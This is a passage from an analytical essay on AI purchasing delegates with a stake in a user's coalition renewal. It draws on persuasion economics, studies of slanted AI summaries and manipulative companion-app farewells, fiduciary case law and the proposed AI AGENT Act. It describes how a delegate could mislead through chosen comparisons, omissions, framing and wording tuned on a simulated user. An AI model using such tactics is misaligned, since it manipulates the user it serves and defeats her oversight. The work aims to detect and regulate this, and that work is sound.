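| Facts chosen | "Your five best orders saved you $200." | "On 21 of your 40 orders, you'd have paid less alone." |
| Comparison | "You paid $600 less than list price." | "Counting the fee, you paid $20 more than you would have alone." |
| Cost of leaving | "You would need accounts with eleven new suppliers." | "I can move your orders in an afternoon." |
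| Uncertainty | "Prices outside the coalition could rise next year." | "The coalition can't promise the same discounts next year." |
| Timing | "Your membership ends at midnight." | "Your membership ends in four weeks." |
| Left out | An offer from another coalition, which the delegate turned down in March | The coalition's free repairs, which Mara hasn't needed yet |

The five best orders saved $40 each on average. If Mara took them as typical, she would expect to save $1,600 over 40 orders. She actually saved $100 before the fee, or $2.50 an order, compared with the prices she could have got alone.

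The choice of comparison matters even more, because it can make a loss look like a gain. Mara wouldn't pay list price if she left, so the $600 is irrelevant to her decision. She needs to compare against her outside option, the $4,500 she would have paid alone. In the trial by Herdağdelen and colleagues, the agent had most of its influence through early analytical choices like this one.

Both lines about what leaving would involve are true, because the delegate would open the eleven accounts itself. Mara has never left the coalition, so she can't check the estimate she gets against her own experience. In the role-swap test, a model used switching costs as an argument, though the information it was given didn't mention them.

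The lines about next year's prices convey almost nothing, since prices could move either way inside the coalition or outside it. But a delegate that mentions this risk for only one option makes that option look like a gamble and the other look safe. It can also describe the same outcome as a gain or as a loss. *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models* (2026) tested this with choices between a safe option and a gamble, worded in terms of lives saved or lives lost. The wording shifted students' decisions by 19 percentage points when they had opened at most one card of extra information, but made no clear difference when they had opened more. Since the students chose how many cards to open, this might mean that information protects people, or only that careful readers are harder to sway.

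The same experiment suggests that a delegate could pick up a slant before it writes a word. Two of the six models had gaps of 28 to 66 points between the two wordings even when they could open cards. If the coalition's renewal notice talks about what members stand to lose, a delegate built on such a model might pass that leaning on. (Earlier work had found reasoning models largely insensitive to this kind of wording.)

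A briefing that arrives the evening before the deadline leaves Mara no time to ask anyone else for a quote. With four weeks' notice, she could place a few orders on her own and see what they cost. Omissions are even harder to notice. Mara doesn't know that another coalition made her an offer in March, so she has no reason to ask why her delegate turned it down.

### How far summaries move their readers

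The closest measurements come from AI summaries of texts such as product reviews and search results. *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content* (Alessa, Somane and colleagues, 2025) compared summaries with their source texts. On average, 26.42% of the summaries had a different sentiment from the source, for instance neutral where the source was positive. In 10.12% of cases, the summary gave extra weight to the early parts of the text. A delegate that did the same would tell Mara more about January than about July.

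Nobody had asked these models to slant anything, and the slant wasn't always favorable. *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?* (2025), an earlier version of the paper, found that the most common change in product reviews was from positive to neutral. This happened in 6% to 7% of cases for three of the models and 21% for the fourth. A delegate that made the same change when describing Mara's year would be unfair to a good coalition.

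UC San Diego's *How Much Does Chatbot Bias Influence Users?* reports an experiment in which 70 people read either original product reviews or slanted AI summaries of them. Those who read summaries said they would buy the product in 84% of cases, compared with 52% for those who read the originals. (The paper calls this "32% more likely", but it is a difference of 32 percentage points.) The researchers had picked examples in which the sentiment changed drastically, such as from negative to positive, so the effect of an ordinary summary is presumably much smaller. The models were also mostly small or old, and a current one may slant fewer summaries, but readers would be no better at resisting the slanted ones.

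Some evidence suggests that AI review summaries on commercial sites favour the seller. *Soft Deception by Design*, a researcher's slides hosted by the US Federal Trade Commission, reports that AI summaries of hotel reviews had a sentiment score 0.23 higher than the reviews on average. The gap was up to 0.45 for low-quality hotels, and it was also larger for hotels with few reviews. If renewal briefings were slanted in the same way, mediocre coalitions with short records would benefit most. Another set of slides, *When AI Disclosure Backfires*, gives CarMax and Newegg as examples of sites whose review summaries list only positive points.

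Whoever writes the record can also influence the summary. Zhai and Ching (2026) argue that Amazon's AI summaries over-represent fake reviews. The software looks for themes that many reviews share, and fake reviews resemble one another more than real ones do. A supplier in Mara's coalition that filed the same positive delivery note 200 times might skew her delegate's summary in a similar way, even if the delegate had no stake in the decision.

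The largest of these experiments found smaller effects. Xu, Dash and colleagues (2025), in *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes*, showed 2,004 people mock search results on four debated health topics. Some pages had an AI summary that stressed either benefits or harms. Readers' attitudes moved toward the summary by about a quarter of a standard deviation in either direction. Their intentions moved reliably only after summaries that stressed harms, though the difference between the two types of summary wasn't significant. Putting the summary at the top of the page instead of the middle affected attitudes but not intentions.

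Summaries that stressed benefits had more effect on people who knew little about the topic and on people who trusted AI more. Mara fits both descriptions, because she has paid little attention to the coalition all year and trusts her delegate enough to let it shop for her.

Shu, Karell and colleagues (2026) gave people AI accounts of two historical events, one of them the Seattle General Strike of 1919, in *How latent and prompting biases in AI-generated historical narratives influence opinions*. Daniel Karell, the senior author, says in AlphaGalileo's *AI's hidden bias* that such accounts can influence opinion even when they are accurate and nobody has prompted the model to persuade. He calls the effects modest but thinks they could compound for people who often ask chatbots for facts. The same could happen to Mara, who gets one renewal briefing a year but hears from her delegate all year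 about how the orders are going.

### What happens when someone says goodbye

The delegate gets another chance to tilt the decision after Mara reads the briefing and says she wants to leave. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, studied that moment in companion apps, which offer an AI friend or partner. Most of these apps earn money from subscriptions, extras or advertising, so their makers gain when users stay.

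The researchers had the model GPT-4o play a user for four exchanges and then send a farewell, 200 times on each of six popular apps. Two of them marked the replies that were manipulative, such as those that made the user feel guilty, hinted at something worth staying for, or ignored the goodbye. The rate was 59% for PolyBuzz, 57% for Talkie, 31% for Replika, 26.5% for Character.ai and 13.5% for Chai. The headline figure of 37.4% is the average of these five. The sixth app, Flourish, had no manipulative replies, and including it lowers the average to 31%. Flourish belongs to a public benefit corporation and was the only one of the six that didn't sell premium extras. That fits the idea that revenue drives the behaviour, though one app isn't enough to establish it.

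To test whether the replies work, the team had 1,161 people chat with a bot for 15 minutes and then say goodbye. Each person got one of six replies and could leave at once or stay for up to ten more minutes.

| Type of reply | Further messages (average) | Further time (average) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary goodbye | 0.23 | 16 seconds |
| Says the bot needs the user | 0.93 | 42 seconds |
| Says the user is leaving too soon | 0.98 | 43 seconds |
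| Presses the user for an answer | 1.46 | 55 seconds |
| Pretends to hold the user back | 1.59 | 63 seconds |
| Hints at something still to say | 3.60 | 98 seconds |

The reply that worked best was also among the mildest: "Oh, okay. But before you go, I want to say one more thing." It contains nothing false, and people who got it stayed out of curiosity. Other replies drew short, angry retorts. Enjoyment did not explain any of the extra time. In 75% of the 250 conversations reviewed in which people had kept writing, the person said again that they wanted to leave.

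If Mara says "leave", her delegate could do the same thing by replying, "Before I file that, there's something about next year's terms you haven't seen." If there is something, she would want to know, but the delegate should have included it in the briefing. The parallel is loose in one respect, because the experiment measured about a minute of extra chat and Mara would be committing herself for a year.

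Companies do have a reason to hold back. In the team's last experiment, manipulative farewells also made people more inclined to drop the app and speak badly of it, especially when the language was coercive or needy. HBS AI Institute's *The Prompt* (2026), which summarizes the research, adds that curiosity drew people in less when they perceived an intent to manipulate them. So it might help Mara to be suspicious.

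### How much a suspicious reader can recover

How much it helps depends largely on what she can check. She can't check the delegate's estimate of her outside option, and the delegate can give any figure without penalty. Economists call such claims cheap talk. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) shows that when an adviser's interests differ from the listener's, the adviser stays vague by dividing the range of possible facts into intervals and revealing only which interval contains the truth. The closer their interests are, the more informative the advice can be.

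Take a decision that isn't yes or no, such as what share of her shopping Mara should put through the coalition. Suppose the best share for her is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and the delegate always wants it to be higher by an amount b. The delegate can say "low" or "high", with the boundary at x. Mara responds with the midpoint of the interval, which is x/2 for "low" and (1 + x)/2 for "high". The delegate will only report honestly if, when the truth is exactly x, it is indifferent between those two responses. So its own favourite share, x + b, has to be halfway between them:

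x + b = ½ [x/2 + (1 + x)/2], which gives x = ½ − 2b

If the delegate wants a share 0.1 higher than is best for Mara, "low" covers everything up to 0.3 and "high" covers the rest. She can't get a third category from it. Once that difference reaches 0.25, the "low" interval disappears and she learns nothing.

On a yes-or-no renewal, a delegate that wants a yes regardless of the facts will say whatever produces one, so Mara should ignore what it says. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Cheap Talk* lecture notes describe the two extremes: with common interests the adviser can reveal everything, and with directly opposed interests its words carry no information.

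Mara can check other parts of the briefing, because her bank statement shows what she paid. Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, considered a salesman who can withhold facts but can't misstate them. A sensible buyer assumes the worst about anything he withholds, so he ends up disclosing everything. Suppose the coalition's net saving for Mara is equally likely to be $100, $0 or −$100, and the delegate can either show her the figure or stay silent. If it is $100, the delegate shows it. Silence then means $0 or −$100, which averages −$50, so the delegate does better to show a figure of $0 too. Silence can then only mean −$100.

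As Milgrom points out, this argument works only if Mara can check the statement "I have reported everything I know". If her delegate might never have compared the coalition with solo prices, its silence about them is much weaker evidence. She also has to know that there is something the delegate could be leaving out. *Rationalizable Screening and Disclosure under Unawareness* (2025) models a party that can choose whether to alert the other side to a possibility the other side hasn't thought of. Staying silent can be the better choice, depending on how the other side is likely to react. The March offer is such a possibility for Mara.

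The cost of disclosure is less of an obstacle. *Random Disclosure Costs* (2026) finds that full disclosure can survive if the cost never exceeds the value that the worst news would imply. A delegate can attach the whole year's record with almost no effort. But Mara would still have to read it, and Milgrom also shows that if a buyer can take in only k of N facts, the salesman reports the k most favourable ones.

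The line about Mara's five best orders is an example, with k = 5 and N = 40. If the smallest saving among the five was $25, a sceptical Mara would conclude that none of the other 35 orders saved her more than $25. She then wouldn't expect to save $1,600 a year, but she still wouldn't know that those 35 orders cost her $100 more in total than buying alone.

People are often less sceptical than this. In *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) had people play a simple disclosure game in which senders revealed good news and withheld bad news. Many receivers weren't suspicious enough of silence unless they got repeated feedback. Mara gets little feedback, because she makes this decision once a year and, if she renews, never finds out how leaving would have gone.

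### Persuading someone who knows what you are doing

Suppose that Mara is as suspicious as she should be and that her delegate reports every result truthfully. The delegate can still influence her decision by choosing what to investigate, as *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) shows. In the paper's example, a prosecutor decides what to investigate but must report the full outcome. The judge starts out believing that 30% of defendants are guilty, and convicts when guilt is at least as likely as innocence. A perfect investigation would lead to convictions in 30% of cases. The prosecutor can get more convictions with an investigation that incriminates every guilty defendant and 3/7 of the innocent ones. Incriminating results then come from guilty defendants in 30% of all cases and from innocent ones in another 30%. Guilt is as likely as innocence after such a result, so the judge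 convicts in 60% of cases, despite knowing exactly how the prosecutor designed the investigation.

Mara's renewal works the same way. Suppose renewing is worth +10 to her if the coalition will serve her well next year and −20 if it won't, while leaving is worth 0. She puts the chance of good service at 0.6. With no further information, renewing is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2 on average, so she leaves. An honest delegate tells her which case she is in, so she renews only in the good one and gains 0.6 × 10 = 6 on average.

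Now suppose the delegate always recommends renewal in the good case and recommends it with probability q in the bad case. If Mara follows its advice, she gains 6 − 8q on average. Following a recommendation to renew is therefore worthwhile for her as long as q is at most 0.75, where the expected gain from the good case equals the expected loss from the bad one (0.6 × 10 = 0.4 × 0.75 × 20).

| What the delegate does | How often Mara renews | Her average gain |
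|---|---|---|
| Gives no briefing | 0% | 0 |
| Is honest (q = 0) | 60% | 6 |
| Recommends renewal in half of bad cases (q = 0.5) | 80% | 2 |
| Recommends renewal in three quarters of bad cases (q = 0.75) | 90% | 0 |
| Always recommends renewal, and Mara knows it | 0% | 0 |
| Always recommends renewal, and Mara thinks it honest | 100% | −2 |

At q = 0.75, Mara renews 90% of the time instead of 60% and is no better off than if she had no delegate. A recommendation to renew raises the chance of good service from 60% to 67%, but at 67% she is exactly indifferent between renewing and leaving, so she gains nothing from acting on it. Knowing the delegate's policy doesn't help her either, because these figures already assume that she knows it. She does benefit from being able to trust a recommendation to leave, because this delegate never recommends leaving a good coalition.

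The delegate can tilt the decision toward renewal without describing a bad coalition as a good one. It can choose a test that every good coalition and three quarters of bad ones pass, then report the result truthfully. One such test might be "Did we pay less than list price?"

### What changes when the adviser knows Mara well

Kamenica and Gentzkow assume that the judge sees which investigation the prosecutor chose and that the prosecutor can't distort or conceal the result. A delegate that controls the record can get around both conditions. It already knows how the year went when it writes the briefing, so it could compare the coalition with list prices, last year's prices and the neighbours' prices, then show Mara only the comparison that most favours the coalition. If she believes it made no other comparison, she is closer to the last row of the table, where she loses 2, than to the row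 where she gains 0.

She can't easily find out, either. *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar, 2026) lists information an AI agent has that its supervisor lacks. The agent may not pass on everything in its context window (the text it is working from). Nobody can readily read its reasons off its internal parameters, and it typically composes any explanation afterwards. Supervisors usually respond by checking the work, but Rauba and colleagues point out that checking takes more effort when work is delegated. Their paper is mainly about software that supervises other software, and Mara has less time to check than a program does.

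Making the delegate somewhat more trustworthy may not help Mara. *Persuasion via Weak Institutions* analyses a report that sometimes follows its announced method and is otherwise dictated by an interested party. Suppose Mara's delegate follows its announced policy with probability c and otherwise always recommends renewal. If c is below 0.25, the delegate recommends renewal in more than 75% of bad cases, so she ignores it and leaves. If c is 0.25 or more, the delegate can make its announced policy honest enough to bring that rate back to 75%, and she renews 90% of the time. At c = 0.5, for example, the announced policy would recommend renewal in half of bad cases. An audit that raised c from 0.2 to 0.3 would therefore increase renewals from 0% to 90%, benefiting the interested party but leaving Mara's average gain at 0.

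The delegate's knowledge of Mara also makes matters worse. To leave her exactly indifferent, it has to know how much she would lose in a bad year. A stranger might know only that the loss is either 20 or 30, with equal odds. Setting q at 0.75 would then work only if the loss is 20, for an average renewal rate of 45%, while setting it at 0.5 would work in both cases, for a rate of 80%. The stranger would choose 0.5, which leaves Mara with an average gain of 2. Her privacy is therefore worth 2 to her. She gave it up so that the delegate could serve her better, but a delegate that knows her loss is 20 can raise q to 0.75 and take that gain away.

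A delegate could tailor its wording as well as its choice of facts. *Information Design With Large Language Models* (2025) extends the theory of persuasion to cover an adviser's phrasing. Phrasing affects each person differently and not always rationally, so it has been hard to optimise. The paper uses language models to explore and exploit these effects, drawing on work in which such models simulate human behaviour. A delegate with a year of Mara's messages could in principle test twenty versions of a briefing on a simulated Mara and send the real Mara the version that worked best.

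### Telling a tilted briefing from a correct one

A favourable briefing may be right. In the worked example, the coalition would serve Mara well six times in ten, and even the tilted delegate (q = 0.75) is right in two thirds of the cases where it recommends renewal. An honest delegate recommends renewal 60% of the time and the tilted one 90%, so one such recommendation is weak evidence of tilt, being only 1.5 times as likely to come from the tilted delegate. If Mara started out thinking the two equally likely, she would need five annual recommendations to renew in a row to become 88% confident that hers was tilted. A recommendation to leave is more informative, because an honest delegate is four times as likely to make one (40% against 10%).

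The delegate's maker could see thousands of renewals in one season, but couldn't detect a tilt from the rate of renewal recommendations alone. If 90% of coalitions served their members well, an honest delegate would recommend renewal 90% of the time. The maker would also need to know how the renewals turned out, for instance by comparing what members paid over the following year with what similar people paid outside. Honest delegates make mistakes too, but some of those mistakes should be telling people to leave coalitions that suited them. If nearly all the mistakes favour the coalition, the delegate is probably tilted. To check this, someone would have to track the people who left, which a coalition has little reason to do.

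Mara's old briefings may also hold evidence. If her delegate compared the coalition with solo prices last year and with list prices this year, she can ask whether the change made the coalition look better. One such change may have an innocent reason, but if four all favoured the coalition, the probability of that happening by chance would be 1 in 16, assuming each was as likely to hurt as to help.

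The quickest evidence would come from a simpler version of the role-swap test. Someone with access to the delegate would keep its role fixed and raise all the coalition's prices by 2%, then 5%, then 10%. In Mara's case the coalition is already $20 more expensive than buying alone, so a recommendation to renew needs some other justification, such as the free repairs or the time she saves. If the delegate states how much those benefits are worth to her and switches to "leave" once the extra cost exceeds that amount, the briefing was probably sound. If it still recommends renewal at 10%, when she would be paying $460 more than she would alone, it probably isn't responding to the record.

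## Fiduciary duties for a delegate with a stake

Mara would need years of briefings or access to her delegate itself to find out whether its advice is biased. Judges have long had the same problem with trustees, lawyers and company directors, and they mostly deal with it by not asking whether they were biased. These people are fiduciaries, which means the law requires them to act loyally for someone who has entrusted them with power or judgement. A fiduciary who has a stake that the person they act for hasn't approved can be liable even if the advice was good.

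English law regulates fiduciaries' conflicts of interest with two rules. The no-conflict rule forbids fiduciaries to act where their own interest could conflict with their duty to the principal. The no-profit rule makes them hand over whatever they gain from their position. Neither rule covers what the principal has authorised, so taking the $120 that Mara knowingly pays for membership isn't a breach. But suppose the coalition secretly gives her delegate's maker $15 of each renewing member's fee. If the maker is her fiduciary, it breaks the no-conflict rule when its delegate advises her on renewing, and it owes her the $15 from her renewal under the no-profit rule.

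In *Rukhadze v Recovery Partners GP Ltd* (2025), the UK Supreme Court refused to allow the kind of defence the maker would naturally raise, that Mara would have renewed anyway. Inner Temple Library's *The no-profit rule and but-for causation* (2025) explains that liability doesn't depend on whether the principal would have made the same profit, or would have let the fiduciary keep it if asked. The rule suits Mara's case well, because she based her decision on the delegate's own briefing, and nobody can say what she would have done with a different one. All seven justices agreed on the result, though Mondaq, a legal news site, reports that three disagreed with the reasoning.

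### A lease and a block of shares

The strict approach goes back to *Keech v Sandford* (1726), a case about renewing a lease. As reported on judy.legal, a man had left the lease of a market's profits to a trustee to hold for a child. Before the lease ran out, the trustee asked the lessor to renew it for the child. The lessor refused because the lease covered only profits, leaving no goods to seize if the rent went unpaid, and a child couldn't make a binding promise to pay it. The trustee then took the new lease himself.

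The Lord Chancellor did not find fraud, but he ordered the trustee to assign the lease to the child and account for the profits he had made since the renewal. He conceded that it might seem hard for the trustee to be "the only person of all mankind who might not have the lease". He thought the consequences of any other rule were obvious, but he doesn't explain them in judy.legal's text. Presumably he meant that a trustee who could take the lease after a refusal to renew it for the child would not try hard to prevent that refusal, and no court could tell how hard he had tried.

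Mara has the same problem with the offer her delegate turned down in March. She can't tell whether the delegate pushed for better terms or rejected the offer because it would have taken her orders out of the coalition. In both cases, a term is ending and someone with a stake is dealing with the other side out of the principal's sight.

The two cases also differ in ways that matter. The trustee gained because the child's lease ended and he took the child's place. Mara's delegate gains if her membership continues, and both would stay in the coalition. The child had no decision to make, so nobody gave the child a slanted briefing. The remedy was also easier, since a court can transfer a lease and count the profits. It can't order a delegate to hand over computing power it has already used, or a habit of protecting its partners.

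The facts would be closer to *Keech* if a supplier refused to extend Mara's discount to her as an individual and her delegate then obtained it for the coalition. On the reasoning in that case, she might have a claim to the discount even after leaving the coalition. The Lord Chancellor also said that the trustee "should rather have let it run out" than have taken the lease for himself. A sunset clause similarly lets a coalition expire when nobody can be trusted to recommend renewal.

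*Boardman v Phipps* (1967) is harsher, because everyone gained. Boardman was the solicitor to a family trust that owned 8,000 of the 30,000 shares in a textile company. He and Tom Phipps, a beneficiary, thought the company was badly run. The trust couldn't buy more shares without a court's permission, so the two men bought most of the rest with their own money, using what they had learned while representing the trust, and reorganised the business. They made roughly £75,000 for themselves and £47,000 for the trust. The House of Lords accepted that they had acted honestly, but held by three to two that they must account for their profit, less a generous allowance for their work and skill. According to Mondaq, the Supreme Court declined to depart from that decision in *Rukhadze*.

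This is closer to how a coalition is supposed to work. A maker might learn what its customers pay for boiler repairs, use that knowledge to build a purchasing coalition, and save Mara $100 a year before the fee. *Boardman* suggests that if the maker were Mara's fiduciary and had never asked for her consent, her saving would not excuse its profit.

But Boardman and Phipps made their money by trading shares, and they weren't advising anyone on whether to stay in an arrangement. They also drew on the affairs of only one trust, whereas a coalition's profit might come from the combined data of 10,000 households, and a court would struggle to say how much of it belonged to Mara. If she had agreed to the pooling when she joined, the question would be what her agreement covered.

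### Consent from a principal whom the delegate informs

The principal's consent lifts both rules. The American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006), an influential summary of US law, sets out the conditions in section 8.06. The agent must act in good faith, deal fairly with the principal, and disclose the material facts that it knows, has reason to know, or should know would reasonably affect her judgement. Her consent must cover either a specific act or a specified type of act that could reasonably be expected in the ordinary course of the relationship.

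Mara's consent to advice from a delegate with a stake counts only if she is informed, and that delegate is the one informing her. She relies on its information both when she decides whether to accept the conflict and when she decides on the renewal. This problem also arises with human fiduciaries. Boardman had written to the beneficiaries about his plans, but the courts found that the one who later sued hadn't been told enough to consent.

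Liability offers a partial way out of this circle. If the delegate leaves out the $15, the maker is as liable as if Mara had never consented, so the maker has a reason to disclose it if there is a fair chance that somebody will find out. The words "should know" also help. A delegate can't report a lean that it can't detect in itself, but its maker could run a role-swap test, and a court might decide that a company offering renewal advice should know what such a test would show.

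Other parts of section 8.06 favour the maker. An agent needn't disclose facts that the principal has indicated she doesn't want to know. If Mara once told her delegate to keep things short, the maker could argue that she had declined the details. The maker could also ask her, when she joins, to consent once to conflicted advice at every future renewal. By the fourth year the payment might have risen from $15 to $60, and her first-year consent would be poor evidence that she accepted the increase.

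A merger makes consent harder still. Section 8.06 separately requires an agent that acts for several principals in a transaction between them to tell each one that it acts for the others, and to disclose the facts that would reasonably affect that principal's judgement. If a merged agent told Mara how much the other members would lose if she left, she could use that to demand better terms from them, but without that information her consent would not be fully informed.

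### Whether a delegate with a stake should advise at all

Barring conflicted advice protects Mara from a biased delegate but can also deprive her of a useful one. Trust lawyers have debated the same tradeoff. Under the traditional American rule, trustees must act solely in the beneficiary's interest. Once a court finds an unauthorised conflict, it makes "no further inquiry" into whether the deal was fair. In *Questioning the Trust Law Duty of Loyalty* (2005), Yale law professor John Langbein proposed letting trustees defend themselves by proving that they had acted prudently and in the beneficiary's best interest, even if they also gained.

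Langbein argued that the strict rule came from a time when courts were bad at establishing facts and trustees could easily hide what they had done. Courts can now demand records and question witnesses, so he thought the rule now blocked too many deals that would have helped the beneficiary. The law had also made so many exceptions, such as for banks that deposit trust money with themselves, that the principle no longer described what trustees did.

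Melanie Leslie replied in *In Defense of the No Further Inquiry Rule* (2005) that beneficiaries often struggle to monitor a trustee. The trustee controls the information and can usually make a plausible case for a deal afterwards. Defenders of the strict rule add that a trustee who finds a good deal can ask the beneficiaries or a court to approve it first.

The earlier example of Mara's renewal shows why the disagreement between Langbein and Leslie matters. If Mara follows the advice of a delegate that recommends renewal in a share q of bad cases, she gains 6 − 8q on average. If the law bars the delegate from advising her, she leaves and gets 0. The bar therefore makes her worse off by 6 on average if the delegate is honest (q = 0) and by 2 if q is 0.5. It helps her only if q is above 0.75 and she would otherwise have followed the advice. Langbein in effect expects courts to keep q low by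 examining cases afterwards, and Leslie doubts that they can.

Langbein's point about evidence fits a delegate better than a human trustee in some respects. A delegate can log every order and offer. A tester can rerun the delegate on the same year's record with the stake removed, which no court can do with a trustee. But the log won't contain comparisons the delegate never made, and the maker may have replaced the model by the time Mara complains.

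One compromise would be to let the delegate give facts but no recommendation. This is less safe than it sounds, because the delegate would still choose the facts, and the trial by Herdağdelen and colleagues suggests that such early choices matter most. The restriction might help if someone else fixed the list of facts in advance, for instance by requiring every declined offer and a comparison with prices outside the coalition. However, the delegate would still be estimating those prices.

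Or the delegate could withdraw. A lawyer who withdraws over a conflict hands the file to another lawyer. If Mara's delegate withdrew without doing the same, she would reach the deadline with no briefing, and her membership might lapse even if she would be better off keeping it.

In *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation*, Lange (2026) uses fiduciary doctrine's sequence of steps for dealing with conflicts of interest. A fiduciary must eliminate a conflict if possible. If not, they must neutralise it by keeping it from shaping their judgement. If they can't do that either, they must stop the activity. Lange treats the conflict itself as the breach, whether or not it harms anyone.

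This order partly settles the dispute, because some stakes in a renewal are much easier to remove than others. The strict rule makes sense for a stake like the $15, since a maker that wants its delegate to advise can give up the money. Mara then gets better advice instead of silence, a benefit the calculation above leaves out. For the delegate's interest in shared data, or a learned tendency to protect partners, Langbein's approach seems better, provided the maker has to prove that the stake doesn't change the advice. A merged agent can't be insulated from the coalition at all, so it should hand over the file and leave the advice to someone else.

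### Who would owe the duty

A court can't usefully order software to repay $15. Genasci Smith, Wu and King (2026) point out in *Designing Loyalty*, a brief for Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, that AI agents have no legal personhood and no assets to satisfy a judgment. They would put the duty of loyalty on the companies that develop agents and those that deploy them to users. They doubt that courts would impose this duty on their own initiative, because agency law requires the principal to have direct control over the agent's actions, and the law treats software as an instrument of the person using it. They conclude that the duty will have to come from a statute or regulation.

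Under the proposal, companies would have to disclose commercial relationships that could influence the agent, such as referral fees and revenue sharing. They couldn't steer users toward their own products or partners in ways that materially undermine the user's interests. They would need the user's informed consent to use data for anything except carrying out the user's instructions, and the user's approval before certain high-stakes actions. The maker of Mara's delegate would have to reveal the $15 but could apparently keep it if the advice didn't materially harm her, which is closer to Langbein's position than to *Boardman*.

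Genasci Smith and colleagues would apply the duty first in regulated sectors such as healthcare and finance, so a purchasing coalition might have to wait. The duty would cover an agent only when it acts within the scope of its delegated authority. Mara's delegate plainly does so when it orders a boiler part, but less clearly when it advises her on renewal, because she has kept that decision for herself. A statute modelled on the brief would need to state that the delegated task includes advice about the delegate's own arrangements.

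Lange bases the duty on the facts of the relationship. Developers design assistants that present themselves as acting for the user and invite her to rely on them, and he argues that this amounts to an undertaking to act in her interest, even if the terms of service deny it. A general-purpose assistant would qualify if someone had used it for months, given it custom instructions and entrusted it with personal context. Mara's delegate would easily meet that test. However, Lange describes what developers owe their users and how they should organise themselves, and doesn't offer users a remedy they could seek in court.

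His account does have an advantage for coalitions, because it assigns duties according to control. Whoever sets the training objectives owes loyalty in setting them, and parties that share control share the duties. If the coalition's operator wrote the delegate's standing instructions, it would owe Mara loyalty alongside the model's developer. But Lange defers conflicts between users whose interests can't all be served at once, and coalitions have such conflicts all the time. If a coalition secures twenty discounted boilers for twenty-one households, loyalty to each household doesn't determine which one goes without.

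Erickson (2026), in *Who Does Your AI Work For?*, argues that the duty arises when a conversational agent is designed to seem like an advisor. An agent with a conflict would have to disclose it, eliminate it or refuse to answer, and the legal duty could rest on the companies behind the agent. Erickson suggests disclosure whenever a reasonable person would consider the agent compromised by its ownership, financial interests or political incentives. That test would cover the $15 but would probably miss a delegate's leniency toward partners it has worked with all year, because a reasonable person wouldn't know to look for it.

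### Whether current systems could meet it

Lange gives a reason to think that many companies could accept the duty and still be unable to perform it. A human financial adviser's commission is separate from her judgement, so her firm can remove the commission and leave her judgement intact. But if a developer has trained an assistant to keep users engaged, the commercial interest has helped form the assistant's judgement, and current methods struggle to separate the two. In Mara's case, suppose the maker had trained its delegates partly on how many members renewed. They would still be biased towards renewal even if the maker gave up the $15. By Lange's order, if the maker couldn't neutralise that bias, its delegate would have to stop advising on renewals.

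Erickson answers a broader worry about feasibility by arguing that law firms and medical offices could make the same complaint, yet they manage. Fiduciaries are also allowed honest mistakes. This is partly fair, but a medical practice doesn't have to work out whether its doctors' training has left them with a preference they can't report.

The role-swap results varied so much between models that some current delegates might be able to advise loyally on renewal. But a maker that has never tested its delegate on renewals has no basis for saying that its delegate can.

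The maker might also argue that the delegate developed its lean on its own. According to Forkast, a news site, a California law, AB 316, bars developers and users of AI from arguing in their defense that the AI caused the harm autonomously. Even under that law, Mara would have to show that the maker owed her a duty and broke it.

### The AI AGENT Act

A US Senate bill, the *AI AGENT Act of 2026* (US Senate, 2026), would create such a duty for some agents. Senator Mark Warner introduced it as S. 5051 on 21 July 2026, and it went to the Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation. It was still pending there when the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) analysed it. If it hasn't passed when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, it will lapse and need to be reintroduced.

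The bill builds on a June discussion draft, the Office of Senator Mark Warner's *AI AGENT Act of 2026* (2026). The draft would let people appoint a "custodial user agent" to act for them on large online platforms, and would require the platforms to give that agent access. Tech Policy Press describes one of its targets as "double agents", assistants that work for a platform at the user's expense. Under the draft, an agent may not manage a user's affairs in a way that benefits the agent to the user's detriment, causes her reasonably foreseeable harm, or departs from her directions or reasonable expectations. It must act with ordinary prudence and keep real-time records of its actions for her. Davis Wright Tremaine's account of the introduced bill lists much the same duties.

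The draft is looser about profit than the English rules, since it treats the agent's gain as a problem only if the user suffers. The Office of Senator Mark Warner's *AI AGENT Act Section-by-Section* (2026), a guide to the draft, suggests affiliate links as a possible business model, as long as the agent hasn't "subordinated a consumer's interests to its own". Boardman would probably have kept his profit under such a rule, because his beneficiaries gained too.

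The draft is stricter about consent and doesn't let anyone waive the duties by contract, terms of service or "any form of user consent". This removes half of the circularity, because Mara's acceptance of harmful self-dealing would have no effect even if the delegate talked her into it. She still depends on the delegate for the renewal decision.

### Testing the bill on a coalition's stake

The draft defines a custodial user agent by its dealings with large platforms, those with more than 50 million US customers or subscribers in a month. Mara's delegate qualifies if it shops for her on Amazon, but it may fall outside the bill if her coalition deals only with boiler makers and local suppliers. Even if the delegate qualifies, the ban on self-benefit covers how it accesses or manages her online interactions, purchases and accounts. Filing a renewal might count as managing a purchasing decision,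 but it is much less certain that writing a slanted briefing would.

The draft's ban is worded more narrowly than its purpose. It prohibits benefits to "the custodial user agent", which the draft defines as software, and the draft has a separate term for the company that provides the software. A court would probably read the ban as covering the company's gains, because otherwise it would achieve very little. Extending the ban to a coalition is harder. If Mara renews a bad membership and 10,000 other households gain through better bulk prices, her agent and its provider may not have benefited. After a merger the coalition is the agent, so the ban would fit better, but it still wouldn't cover a gain that went only to the other members.

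The ban on foreseeable harm protects Mara better because it applies regardless of who gains. If her delegate could foresee that the coalition would cost her $20 more than buying alone, and managed her renewal so that she stayed, she wouldn't need to show that the coalition had a stake in her decision. But she would have to prove harm, which the strict rules are meant to make unnecessary, and that could be hard because the free repairs or the time she saved might be worth $20 to her.

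The draft's rule on transferring authority comes closest to addressing coalitions directly. An agent may not transfer a user's authority to another entity or its AI system without her express, specific and revocable authorisation, and the recipient must owe her the same duties. If Mara's delegate lets the coalition's negotiating agent commit her money, that agent would have to be loyal to her as well. She could also revoke the authority mid-year without waiting for the sunset date, though she might still owe the rest of her fee.

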